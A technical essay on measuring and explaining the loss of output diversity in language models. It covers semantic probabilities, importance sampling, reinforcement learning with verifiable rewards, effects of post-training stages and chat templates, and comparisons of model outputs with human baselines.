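The probability of one wording is often much lower than the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. One prompt gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and a reworded prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The probability of "urgent review" falls by more than half, but the total for the shared meaning stays at 0.60.

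The next table applies this to the clock, with invented probabilities for a class that has only three wordings.

| Wording | Plain request | Watchmaker persona | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is a clock. | 0.0002 | 0.30 | 1,500 |
| Time is a ticking clock. | 0.0005 | 0.15 | 300 |
| Time is a clock with no hands. | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 167 |
| Whole class | 0.0010 | 0.50 | 500 |

Scoring only the persona's most common answer gives a plain probability of 0.0002, a fifth of the correct figure, and a ratio three times too high. The error usually goes in this direction, because answers sampled with the persona tend to be the wordings the persona favors most. The error can be very large for answers of a hundred words, because they can be worded in so many ways.

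For short answers, the investigator can list the wordings and add up their probabilities, or fix the opening "Time is a" and score only the next few words. For longer answers, the persona's own samples can estimate the sum for a class $k$:

$$p(k \mid x) = \sum_{y \in k} p(y \mid x, c)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x, c)}$$

This is *importance sampling*. The investigator draws many answers with the persona, gives each clock metaphor a weight of $p(y \mid x)/p(y \mid x,c)$ and every other answer a weight of zero, and averages the weights. In the table, the three wordings have weights of 0.00067, 0.0033 and 0.006, and the average over many draws approaches the correct value of 0.001.

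The third wording contributes 30% of that total but makes up only 5% of the persona's answers, so a small sample could easily miss it and produce an estimate that is too low. With long answers, one or two rare wordings can account for almost all of the total. Repeating the estimate with a different persona that also elicits clocks is a useful check.

### When the interface gives no probabilities

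Many commercial interfaces return only text, so the investigator has to sample the plain request repeatedly and count the clocks. If the true probability of a clock is 0.001, 50 draws will contain none with probability $0.999^{50}$, or 95%. The investigator would need about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With the persona, five draws are enough for a 97% chance. Fifty draws from each context would therefore typically show about 25 clocks with the persona and none without it, and the result would look the same if the plain probability were one in a billion.

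Even when an answer never appears in the plain draws, the upper limit on its probability shows the least that the context could have raised it. Fifty plain draws without a clock put the probability of a clock below 5.8%. If its probability with the persona is really 50%, the persona raised it at least about ninefold. Showing a 500-fold increase would take about 3,000 plain draws, also without a clock.

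Asking the model how likely it is to mention a clock doesn't solve the problem. Dixon distinguishes the probability a model prints as text from the probability it gives to a continuation, and the two need not match. Researchers can calculate the probabilities with an open-weight model, but the results describe that model, not the commercial one.

### Where the content came from

A high ratio doesn't show how much of the answer was in the context. The instruction "Compare time to a clock" names the answer and the watchmaker persona only makes it easy to guess, but both could raise the clock's probability by the same amount.

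Random noise contains no plots or ideas, so it can only influence which of the available answers a model gives. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on several good answers to each prompt while adding random numbers to the vectors that represent special tokens in the prompt. On story prompts, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way had a diversity score of 41.4 with noise and 37.7 when the researchers switched the noise off during writing. The original model scored 30.2 with ordinary sampling. A model trained on the same answers without noise scored 40.1, so the training data probably contributed more to the diversity than the noise did.

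Examples in the context fall between these extremes. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish between two uses of them in *Spectrum Tuning*. Examples can bring out knowledge a model already has, such as how to classify a review. They can also supply information it couldn't have had, such as one person's earlier survey answers, from which it must predict that person's next answer. Sorensen and colleagues call the ability to use such new information *in-context steerability*.

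On tasks that require steerability, the instruction-tuned version of a model was significantly less accurate than the base version in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On standard tests of knowledge and ability, it was more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may create strong priors that examples can't easily override, but they didn't test this explanation.

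The researchers used their own method, Spectrum Tuning, to train a base model on part of a collection of more than 90 tasks, and kept the rest for testing. Each training text contained a task description followed by many valid outputs in random order, and the model learned to predict only the outputs. To test how many answers a model can produce, the researchers drew 100 outputs for each of 22 tasks whose answers software can check. The table shows the average number of different valid outputs across three model families.

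| Model version | Description only | Three examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

Three examples raised the base models' count from 5.8 to 37.2. The examples contain only three answers, so nearly all the others must have come from the model. With only a description, fewer than 20% of the base models' outputs were valid, so the examples probably worked mainly by showing what kind of text to write. This is good evidence that context can select outputs that were already available. The instruction-tuned models gained less from the same examples, so if a new context fails to bring out an answer from such a model, the model may simply be hard to steer. (The counts treat any change in wording as a new answer, which matters more for some tasks than others.)

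### The plain request as a mixture of contexts

One hypothesis would explain why selection is common. A plain request leaves a lot open, including who is asking and what style they want. The model may respond as if it first picked one of many implicit contexts at random and then answered within it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the weight of context $c$ in the mixture. On this view, adding a persona makes one of these contexts explicit. The hypothesis has to specify the contexts and their weights independently of the answers. Otherwise no result could falsify it, because any distribution is a mixture if each answer counts as its own context.

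The hypothesis then predicts a limit on how much a context can raise the probability of a single answer. Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so $p(y \mid x)$ can't be less than $p(c \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, c)$, and the ratio $R$ can't exceed $1/p(c \mid x)$. The clock's ratio of 500 would mean that the watchmaker has a weight of at most 0.2% in the mixture, which is plausible. If the model gave that persona a weight of 5%, a ratio above 20 would contradict the hypothesis.

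The predictions about entropy follow from the identity in the previous section. Drawing contexts with the weights $p(c \mid x)$ gives the pooled answers the same distribution as answers to the plain request, so their entropies are equal. The average entropy within a context, using the same weights, can't be higher than the entropy of answers to the plain request.

Zhang, Xin and Zhong found that answers from varied outlines had higher entropy than answers to the plain prompt. They had told the model to make the outlines as different as possible, which makes unusual outlines far more likely than a plain request would. The higher entropy would contradict the equality if the outlines had instead occurred with the model's own probabilities.

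Suppose a plain request for a metaphor has two implicit contexts. The everyday context has a weight of 90% and always produces a river. The poetic context has a weight of 10% and produces a thief, a weaver, a candle or a debt with equal probability.

| Weights (everyday, poetic) | River | Each other metaphor | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% (plain request) | 90% | 2.5% | 0.67 bits | 1.6 |
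| 50%, 50% (chosen by the investigator) | 50% | 12.5% | 2.00 bits | 4.0 |

Giving the two contexts equal weight raises the effective number from 1.6 to 4, although every metaphor was already available. Higher entropy from varied outlines could therefore come from selection alone. It could equally come from outlines that add new content, as those for the teenager's phone clearly did. The pooled entropy estimate was also probably too high, as the previous section explained, so the result doesn't settle the question.

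A better test would ask for one outline at a time, in separate conversations, without requesting variety. The investigator would calculate how likely the model was to write each outline, generate an answer from it, and score that answer under the plain request. Answers that break the limit on $R$ would be evidence against the hypothesis, at least with the model's own outlines as the implicit contexts. If the limit held and the pooled answers had the same distribution as answers to the plain request, the results would support the hypothesis.

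### The dispute over reinforcement learning

This question has been studied more for training than for context. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts problems, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this adds new solutions or only makes existing ones more likely.

They usually measure it with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt,

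$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A large $k$ works like a low threshold, because a problem with $p$ well above $1/k$ almost always counts as solved.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with many attempts. The table shows one of their experiments, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on other problems from the same collection.

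| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On 30 competition problems, a trained version of the same model solved 19, all among the 23 that the base model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit of what the trained model can do. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, however, raised the success rate at every $k$, as expected if those solutions supplied new content.

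Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The researchers sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, so the results apply to truncated distributions.

Yue and colleagues also ran the likelihood test. They measured the *perplexity* (the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token) of 16 of the trained model's responses to each of two problems under the base model. The responses were about as probable per token as the base model's own more typical responses. However, two problems are a small sample, and an average can hide an improbable step that the response depends on. In a response of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, even though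 the base model would almost never generate that token.

Wu and colleagues compared models problem by problem, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. The trained model ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 problems that its base model didn't, and failed on 175 that the base model solved. Both models solved 2,388. Some of these gains and losses are probably due to chance. If a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is one divided by the number of attempts, two runs of the same model will differ on whether they solve it 47% of the time.

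Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in overall pass@256 doesn't show that training adds nothing. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is almost 100%. Further training on the problem can barely raise it, but still concentrates the model's answers and may make it stop solving other problems. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Even under standard training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable.

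The model may already have been able to solve those problems before training. With 256 failures, a success probability of up to 1.2% is still plausible. When all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, training can only make those attempts less likely, which shifts probability to other answers the model could already give. So the experiment shows that training can make very rare solutions common enough to find, but not that it can create solutions the model had no chance of producing before.

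A rare solution can become common without any new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves the steps of a solution, and the probabilities of those steps multiply. If a solution has 20 steps and each succeeds 70% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about 36% of the time. The solution would count as new by any practical threshold, even though every step was already likely.

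Part of the dispute is about what to call such a change. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that the share of problems a small model solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during training. They take this as evidence that the knowledge was there from the start. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) counts the limit as moved if previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of attempts, so by its rule the same rise would be an expansion. Stating the threshold and the probabilities on both sides of it would remove much of this disagreement.

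Totals can also hide large changes in which outputs a model produces. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with a common method lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4%, so the total fell only slightly. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that a model loses in training as well as its final score. Experiments with contexts can similarly list the output classes that appear only under the plain request, only with the new context, or under both. Comparing two equal-sized batches of plain draws shows how many classes would appear or disappear by chance.

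## Tracing lost diversity to training, prompt format or decoding

To find out whether a model's repetitive answers come from its weights, the prompt format or the decoding settings, an investigator changes one of the three, keeps the other two fixed, and again measures diversity by sampling a single prompt many times.

Comparisons of a base model with its assistant version often vary the prompt format as well as the training, because the assistant receives its prompts inside a chat template and the base model usually doesn't. Testing both models in both formats separates the two effects. The table shows invented results from such a test, measured as the effective number of metaphors, with the same decoding settings throughout.

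| Model | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 8 |
| Assistant | 6 | 2 |

The effective number falls by 8 between the base model with plain text and the assistant with the template. Changing the weights first attributes 4 of this loss to training and 4 to the template. Changing the format first attributes 6 to training and 2 to the template. The splits differ because the template has a larger effect on the assistant than on the base model. Neither split is more correct, so the results should include all four numbers.

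### Training stages

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 with different weights. Olmo 3 is an open model with 7 billion parameters, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. For each of 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about values, the researchers drew 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. They removed any written reasoning and measured the mean pairwise distance between embeddings of the answers.

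Olmo 3 has three lines of post-trained models. The Think models reason in writing, which they learned from examples generated by two other models. The Instruct models answer directly and learned from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without the two stages in between. The table shows how much each stage changed diversity, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

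| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model, but its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62%. This stage therefore raised average diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's. After fine-tuning, Instruct was more diverse than Think on 13 of the 15 tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the wider range of sources explains the difference. But the two models also started from different weights, and a second round of fine-tuning on other data might restore some variety whatever its sources. Training the same base model separately on each dataset would test the explanation.

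The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, preference training raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37. On CRUXEval, where models predict what code does, preference training alone cut Instruct's diversity by 63 points.

RL-Zero kept most of its diversity but improved much less than the final Think model. The base model solved 56% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, and the Think model 93%. A model judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time. RL-Zero's results are therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an equally capable assistant without a loss of diversity.

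Karouzos and colleagues don't say whether the base model received its prompts in the same format as the other models. If it didn't, the diversity losses at the first training stage include the effect of the change in format. Decoding is a less likely explanation because all models used the same decoding settings.

### More varied wording, more similar stories

For story prompts, the n-gram score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the mean distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Someone who counted only n-grams would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse.

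The wording score may have risen partly because each story repeats itself less. Base models often repeat phrases at low temperatures, and the score counts repeats within a story as well as between stories. The embedding result doesn't depend on this explanation, but it doesn't show which plots or themes disappeared. A model judge preferred the final Think model's stories to the base model's 97% of the time, so the loss of variety came with a large gain in judged quality.

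All these scores compare outputs for the same prompt. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separated this *per-input* diversity from *across-input* diversity, which compares outputs for different prompts. A model that writes one fixed story for each prompt has no per-input diversity but can have high across-input diversity. A model that ignores the details of its prompts and always draws from the same fifty stories would look diverse on any single prompt, and only a comparison across prompts would show the overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced both kinds of diversity, according to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of the earlier result.

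Unlike the between-context diversity of earlier sections, across-input diversity is measured over different requests, so some of the variation comes from what each user asked for.

### Narrow models and narrow training data

If a model's outputs become less diverse during fine-tuning, the model may have accurately learned a narrow set of examples, or it may have become narrower than the examples. Comparing the model with its base version can't show which happened.

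*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the model with its target instead. Its measure, the *collision gap*, uses the probability that two random outputs match:

$$\text{collision gap} = P_{\text{model}}(\text{match}) - P_{\text{target}}(\text{match})$$

If two metaphors from the training data match 10% of the time and two from the model match 41% of the time, the gap is 0.31, and the model is too repetitive. A gap of zero means the model's metaphors match as often as those in the data, and a negative gap means the model is too varied.

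According to the paper, supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's collision gap above or below zero, depending on the model and the dataset. More fine-tuning data brought the gap closer to zero for all four models tested, among parseable outputs. These results are evidence against the view that fine-tuning always makes models too repetitive. They also suggest another possible explanation for the 62% loss in the Think line. If the two source models wrote very similar answers, a model that copied them accurately would lose diversity relative to the base model and still have a collision gap near zero. Calculating the gap would require several answers from the source models to each training prompt.

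Researchers can sometimes trace a repeated answer to particular training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno on stories with a lighthouse and a character called Elias. They traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The paper also cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the Think line, so a general rule about which stage is responsible seems unlikely.

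### The chat template

Yun and colleagues kept the weights and decoding settings fixed and changed only the prompt format. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests both in the full chat template and as plain text, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Plain text produced more diverse outputs in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama 3 8B, the mean distance between continuations of a short story was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 with plain text.

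Tests of two formats between the full chat template and plain text help show which part of the template matters. One replaced the special markers with meaningless ones in the same positions, and the other kept only the words "user" and "assistant". Both usually produced less diverse outputs than plain text did, so the effect doesn't depend only on the exact markers. Anything that makes the text look like a chat may be enough to bring out habits the model learned in post-training.

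Higher temperatures increased diversity in both formats, but less with the template. An experiment that tests temperature only with the template could therefore underestimate temperature's effect on diversity.

The plain prompt may increase diversity by partly undoing the instruction tuning. The models learned to answer inside a template, and without it they may behave more like base models, which sometimes continue a request instead of answering it. An embedding measure counts these failures as diversity. To examine the effect of this mismatch, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B once with the template and once without it. The table shows the mean distance between outputs on two story tasks and the share of GSM8K problems solved.

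| Training format | Prompt format | Writing from a prompt | Continuing a short story | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.425 | 0.365 | 39% |
| Template | Plain text | 0.551 | 0.474 | 24% |
| Plain text | Plain text | 0.526 | 0.398 | 44% |

Removing the template only when generating text increased diversity the most but lowered the mathematics score. Training without the template kept the mathematics score high and preserved most of the extra diversity in stories written from a prompt, but only about a third of it in continuations of short stories. Yun and colleagues conclude that training without the template preserves diversity about as well as removing it later. Their story results only partly support this, because some of the extra diversity seems to depend on the mismatch between training with the template and generating without it.

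A comparison of answers to 805 general questions showed a similar pattern. When a reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, the template-trained model did better with the template than without it, and the model trained on plain text did best. Someone who only has access to a finished model therefore loses quality and gains variety by dropping the template, though a developer who can choose the training format may face a smaller trade-off.

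### Written reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues also changed the format by starting each of the Think models' replies with an empty reasoning block, which stopped the models from reasoning. They report that this didn't restore diversity. Averaged over 12 of the 15 tasks, the final model's diversity was 0.118 both with and without reasoning.

The results on the other three tasks, all summarization, contradict the general claim. The table shows diversity and the share of summaries that a model judge preferred to a human-written reference.

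| Task | Diversity with reasoning | Diversity without | Preferred with reasoning | Preferred without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (online posts) | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| XSum (news) | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

Diversity roughly doubled on these tasks, but the summaries became much worse. Some of the increase may come from outputs that failed as summaries. Measuring diversity among the good summaries alone would show how much of it does.

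The overall result is consistent with that of Yun and colleagues, even though one change of format restored diversity and the other mostly didn't, because the two experiments tested different parts of the format. An empty reasoning block leaves the chat template in place, with all the markers that prompt the model to answer as an assistant. Yun and colleagues also found that the template reduced the diversity of Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode turned off, so the template's effect doesn't depend on written reasoning.

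The Think result therefore can't rule out format as a cause of lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the weights, not the format, cause the loss, but they tested only one feature of the format. The weights and the template can also interact, since a model learns what a template means through training. Testing one reasoning model with and without the template, and with and without reasoning, would separate these effects.

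Switching reasoning on or off also made little difference in fiction. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and report that a model's reasoning mode did not change its pattern of overused character names. The content of the reasoning can still matter, since reasoning in other languages produced more varied answers in the experiments described earlier.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

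When a model becomes more accurate, its outputs can become more alike simply because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $P$ on each independent attempt. The average distance between two attempts then combines three kinds of pair:

$$D_{\text{all}} = P^2 D_{\text{right}} + 2P(1-P)\,D_{\text{mixed}} + (1-P)^2 D_{\text{wrong}}$$

As accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, the share of answer pairs in which both are right rises from 25% to 81%. If wrong answers differ from each other more than right ones do, total diversity therefore falls, even when the model can produce as many different correct solutions as before.

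Karouzos and colleagues therefore also calculated diversity using only the correct outputs. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column is the fall in diversity among correct outputs divided by the fall among all outputs.

| Task | All outputs | Correct outputs | Fall among correct outputs, relative to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
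| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (code) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On five of the six tasks, most of the fall in diversity also appears among correct outputs, so removing errors can't explain all of it. The figure for HumanEval, the apparent exception, is unreliable because the base model solved few of the problems and two published tables give its accuracy as 18% and 1.6%. Karouzos and colleagues also put the share for MBPP at 38%, which doesn't match the scores in the table above.

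Scores are also hard to compare between models because only problems with at least two correct outputs are scored. A weak model's score therefore covers fewer problems, probably the easier ones. Comparing the models only on problems that both solved at least twice would avoid this.

Karouzos and colleagues connect diversity among correct answers with *majority voting*, which samples several solutions and keeps the most common final answer. On MATH-Algebra, the RL-Zero model and a Think model without reasoning each solved about 49% of problems on the first attempt. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 points for the Think model, whose correct solutions were half as diverse. But correct solutions all lead to the same final answer, so differences among them add no votes. The RL-Zero model probably gained more because its wrong answers were more scattered, so they rarely outvoted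 the right one.

### Counting the ways to be right

Embeddings can miss real differences between solutions. Two ways to color a graph may be described in almost the same words. The benchmark in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* uses software that checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. Its diversity score is the probability that two correct answers use different solutions:

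$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

Here $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$, and PCMD stands for *pairwise correct-mode diversity*. The number of distinct correct solutions isn't a substitute for PCMD, as two hypothetical models show.

| Accuracy | Solutions, all equally likely | Expected distinct solutions in 8 attempts | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
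| 100% | 2 | 1.99 | 0.50 |

The accurate model finds more solutions in eight attempts because it wastes none of them, although its correct answers are less varied.

On the first three difficulty levels, leading commercial and open models answered 99.1% of questions correctly, with an average diversity (PCMD) of 0.232. The most diverse model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570 but answered only 27.3% correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always had at least one correct answer in eight attempts, but its PCMD was lower than that of much weaker Qwen2.5 models.

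This comparison doesn't show that the weaker models have learned more solutions. A model that guesses can spread its few successes evenly over the possible answers. Guessing is also more likely to succeed on problems with many solutions, and the score covers only problems with enough correct answers.

Comparing a model before and after training gives better evidence about training's effect. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three forms of reinforcement learning on five kinds of problem and repeated each run with five random seeds. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of training method and problem type. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After one form of training, that number was as low as 22.

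One possible explanation for the lost diversity is a feedback loop in training. Every correct solution earns the same reward, but training can only reinforce solutions that appear in the current samples. A solution that is slightly more common therefore receives more reinforcement and becomes more common still. A rare solution may stop appearing, and then it gets no reinforcement.

To break the loop, the researchers stored one example of each correct solution the model had found and trained the model on each one equally often. This raised accuracy and diversity for all three models and all five kinds of problem, compared with the same training without stored examples. The result supports the explanation, although the stored examples also gave the model extra training on correct answers.

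These findings seem to conflict with the 93% that RL-Zero retained. Counting only correct outputs doesn't resolve this, because on GSM8K the RL-Zero models scored between 0.110 and 0.137 and the base model scored 0.135. But the measures and the training both differ. The benchmark models trained for eight passes over a few hundred problems, while most of the RL-Zero models trained on about 105,000 prompts. Repeated training on a small set may concentrate answers more, which would fit the work on overtraining in the previous section.

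### Base models and their training data

Some diversity may already be missing before post-training. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) took openings of three to five tokens from the training data of three model families and compared the next two to four tokens in the data with the models' continuations. They measured diversity with the conditional Vendi score, which they interpret as an effective number of continuations.

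| Source of continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Model, unmodified sampling | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Model, top-p sampling | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Model, most likely token each time | 219 | 176 | 179 |

With unmodified sampling, the scores were 12% below those of the data for OLMo and 8% below for Pythia and GPT-Neo. Top-p sampling lowered the scores by another 3% to 4%. Pythia and GPT-Neo are base models, so post-training can't explain their gaps.

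Always choosing the most likely token gives exactly one continuation per opening, but OLMo still scores 219 because the conditional score uses similar prompts in place of repeated samples, so different continuations of similar openings raise it. OLMo's score of 297 is therefore not the number of continuations it has for each opening, and the 12% is not the share of possible continuations it has lost. If 219 counts as no variation for a given opening, unmodified sampling covers only about two thirds of the distance from 219 to the data's score.

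The continuations are also only two to four tokens long, which is enough to test whether a model completes phrases in fewer ways than people do, but not whether it produces fewer plots, arguments or metaphors. Small gaps could add up over a long text or reflect only minor differences in wording. Web text also contains typing errors and fragments, and a model that reproduces fewer of these would score lower without any loss of ideas.

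The human writer and the model may also have different context. If an opening comes from the middle of a document, the human continuation depends on earlier text that the model never saw. A test with whole paragraphs and several human continuations of each opening would give a better estimate of how much diversity pretraining loses.

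## Comparing a model with people and with other models

Researchers often judge a model's diversity by comparing its answers with people's. Usually, many people each answer a question once, and one model answers the same prompt many times. Each person brings a different history to the question, but the model has the same context every time.

Zhang and colleagues use the example of asking for the best car to buy. One person would probably name the same car every time, while a group would name many. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) makes a similar point about ratings of sentences with "only" and "even". At temperature 1, the model gave the highest possible rating in every "only" trial. The paper describes variation between a model's runs as noise around one judgment, and variation between people as real differences in interpretation.

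A matched comparison has the same structure on both sides.

| Question | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| How consistent is one respondent? | One person, asked repeatedly | One context, sampled repeatedly |
| How much do respondents differ? | Many people, one answer each | Many contexts, one answer each |

Both versions of the comparison are hard to carry out. Unlike a model in a new session, a person remembers earlier answers, so the investigator would have to leave long gaps between repeated questions. For the comparison between respondents, the investigator has to write contexts for the model that differ as much as people's histories do.

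The unmatched comparison is still reasonable if someone wants to use a model in place of a crowd. If a model gave each answer as often as people do, 50 draws from one prompt would vary as much as 50 people. Current models mostly don't do this, even when they have some information about how people vary. *CogGym* (2026) compared ten sampled answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro with the model's explicit prediction of how people's answers would be distributed. In the vast majority of experiments, the prediction was closer to the human data. (Ten draws would differ somewhat from the human distribution even if the model matched it perfectly, so part of the gap is sampling error.)

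A model can use words more evenly than people do. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 did so on word association in one high-temperature condition, although people used words more evenly than any model when completing sentences. The measure is based on word frequencies, so it doesn't show that Gemini had more varied ideas.

### People answering the same request

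The human baseline in NoveltyBench comes from eight of its authors. The table compares their answers with five published GPT-4o answers that the researchers chose to show how the model repeats itself.

| Request | Eight people | GPT-4o, five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name a dappled-gray filly | Eight names, including Oolong and Greg | Silver Mist three times, Luna Cascade, Luna Mist |
| Name a Fields Medal winner | Seven mathematicians | Maryam Mirzakhani four times, Terence Tao once |
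| Best car to get in 2023 | Eight cars | Toyota RAV4 Hybrid five times |

Zhang and colleagues consider this baseline an approximate lower bound on human diversity, because all eight people worked or studied at the same institution. But these people knew what the benchmark was for and may have avoided obvious answers, which would make their answers more diverse. Some of the variety is also not useful, since one of the eight cars is a 2025 model, a strange recommendation for a buyer in 2023.

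*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger baseline of professional work: 1,477 practice problems from a published mathematics curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 teachers on student essays. For each curriculum unit or writing assignment, the researchers compared equal numbers of human and model outputs. They masked details such as names, numbers and quotations, so that replacing "3 apples" with "5 apples" wouldn't count as diversity. They also removed human and model outputs that failed basic quality checks.

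The table shows the average embedding similarity of the masked texts for two of the six models. Lower values mean more diversity.

| Source | Mathematics problems | Essay comments |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.479 | 0.257 |
| GPT-5.2, plain request | 0.693 | 0.409 |
| GPT-5.2, asked for 20 diverse responses | 0.532 | 0.350 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, plain request | 0.603 | 0.380 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, asked for 20 diverse responses | 0.464 | 0.331 |

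When asked for diverse responses, Gemini wrote mathematics problems that were slightly less similar to each other than the human ones, but the kinds of problem changed less. About 49% of the human problems asked students to compute something, compared with 81% of the models' problems under the plain request and 64% under requests for diversity. Fewer than 1% of the models' problems under the plain request asked students to analyze someone's reasoning. The models' shares are averages over all the models, so Gemini's may differ.

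The mathematics comparison isn't fully matched. People wrote the curriculum's problems for separate lessons, while the models received only a summary of the whole unit. Some of the human variety therefore comes from differences between lessons that were missing from the models' prompts. Tan and colleagues also removed duplicate problems from the human set, which would exaggerate the gap if the models' duplicates stayed in.

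The essay comparison is closer because the models received the same essays and assignments as the teachers. Mechanical fixes, such as correcting a spelling, made up 48% of the teachers' comments and 73% of the models', and this difference can't be due to the essays. But the human comments come from 61 people with different habits, and a single teacher might favor mechanical fixes as strongly as a model does.

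### Different models as a population

Using several models adds some variety to the model responses. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from different developers. The Alternative Uses Test asks for creative uses of an object, such as a fork. Forward Flow asks for a chain of words, each suggested by the one before, and the Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The researchers joined each respondent's answers to a prompt into one text, then averaged the embedding distances between respondents.

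| Test | Between people | Between models |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Alternative uses, one-word answers only | 0.850 | 0.708 |
| Forward Flow | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Unrelated words | 0.819 | 0.665 |

The models' answers were much more alike than people's, although individually they were about as original. On the alternative uses task, for example, models averaged 0.711 for originality and people averaged 0.696.

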